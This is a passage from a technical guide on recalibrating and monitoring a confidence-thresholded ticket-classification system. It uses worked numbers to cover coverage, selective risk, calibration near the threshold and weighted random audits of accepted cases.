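Recalibration can become less effective when the inputs change. When Khan and Misri converted some of their test questions to capital letters, Laya's accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and its average group ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The map fitted on ordinary text reduced this ECE to 0.169, while a map fitted on text in capitals reduced it to 0.116. A new source of cases, ticket template or model version is therefore a reason to repeat the procedure.

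Other changes arrive unannounced. A team can report these measures every week or month, with the number of cases behind each:

| Measure | Where the labels come from | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and escalation rate | None needed | A shift in the confidence scale, or a different mix of cases |
| Selective risk | Random sample of accepted cases | Errors that the threshold lets through |
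| Calibration near the threshold | Accepted and escalated cases close to it | A threshold that is now too high or too low |
| Results by class and group | Both samples, split by type | A failure that the average hides |

Changes in coverage show up quickly because measuring it needs no labels, but their cause is ambiguous. In the running example, a rise from 70% to 90% would look the same whether the tickets had become easier or the system had become overconfident. If the system can also abstain or retrieve, the rates of abstention and retrieval each need separate tracking.

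Reviewers already label the escalated cases, so calibration just below the threshold can be checked without extra labelling. If the threshold is 0.75 and the system is right in 90% of the cases it scored between 0.65 and 0.75, it is underconfident in that range. This check only works if the software saves the system's answer for escalated cases. It also helps if reviewers decide before they see that answer, so that it can't influence the label.

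Only an audit of accepted cases reveals confident errors. Suppose 5% of the tickets in the running example start to concern a new product, and the system answers them with a confidence of 0.95 but is right only 40% of the time. For every 1,000 tickets, it now accepts 715 instead of 700, so coverage rises from 70% to 71.5% and the escalation rate falls slightly, which would look like a small improvement on a dashboard without audits. But errors among accepted tickets rise from 80 to 106, and selective risk rises from 11.4% to 14.8%.

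An audit of 300 randomly chosen accepted tickets measures a selective risk of 11.4% to within about 3.6 percentage points, so a single audit could easily miss this rise. Splitting the results by product would make it obvious, because about 21 of the 300 tickets would concern the new product and about 13 of those answers would be wrong, when two or three errors would be normal.

A team can also sample more heavily where it expects errors, as long as it weights the results. Suppose it audits 40 of the 400 tickets in the 95% group and finds 2 errors, then audits 150 of the 300 in the 80% group and finds 30. The raw error rate is 32 out of 190, or 16.8%. Scaling each group back to its real size gives 20 + 60 = 80 errors in 700 tickets, which is the correct 11.4%. Every accepted ticket must have some chance of being audited, including those with a confidence of 1.00. When an audit finds a failing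 group, such as the new product, the team can escalate all of that group's tickets until it has enough labels to recalibrate.
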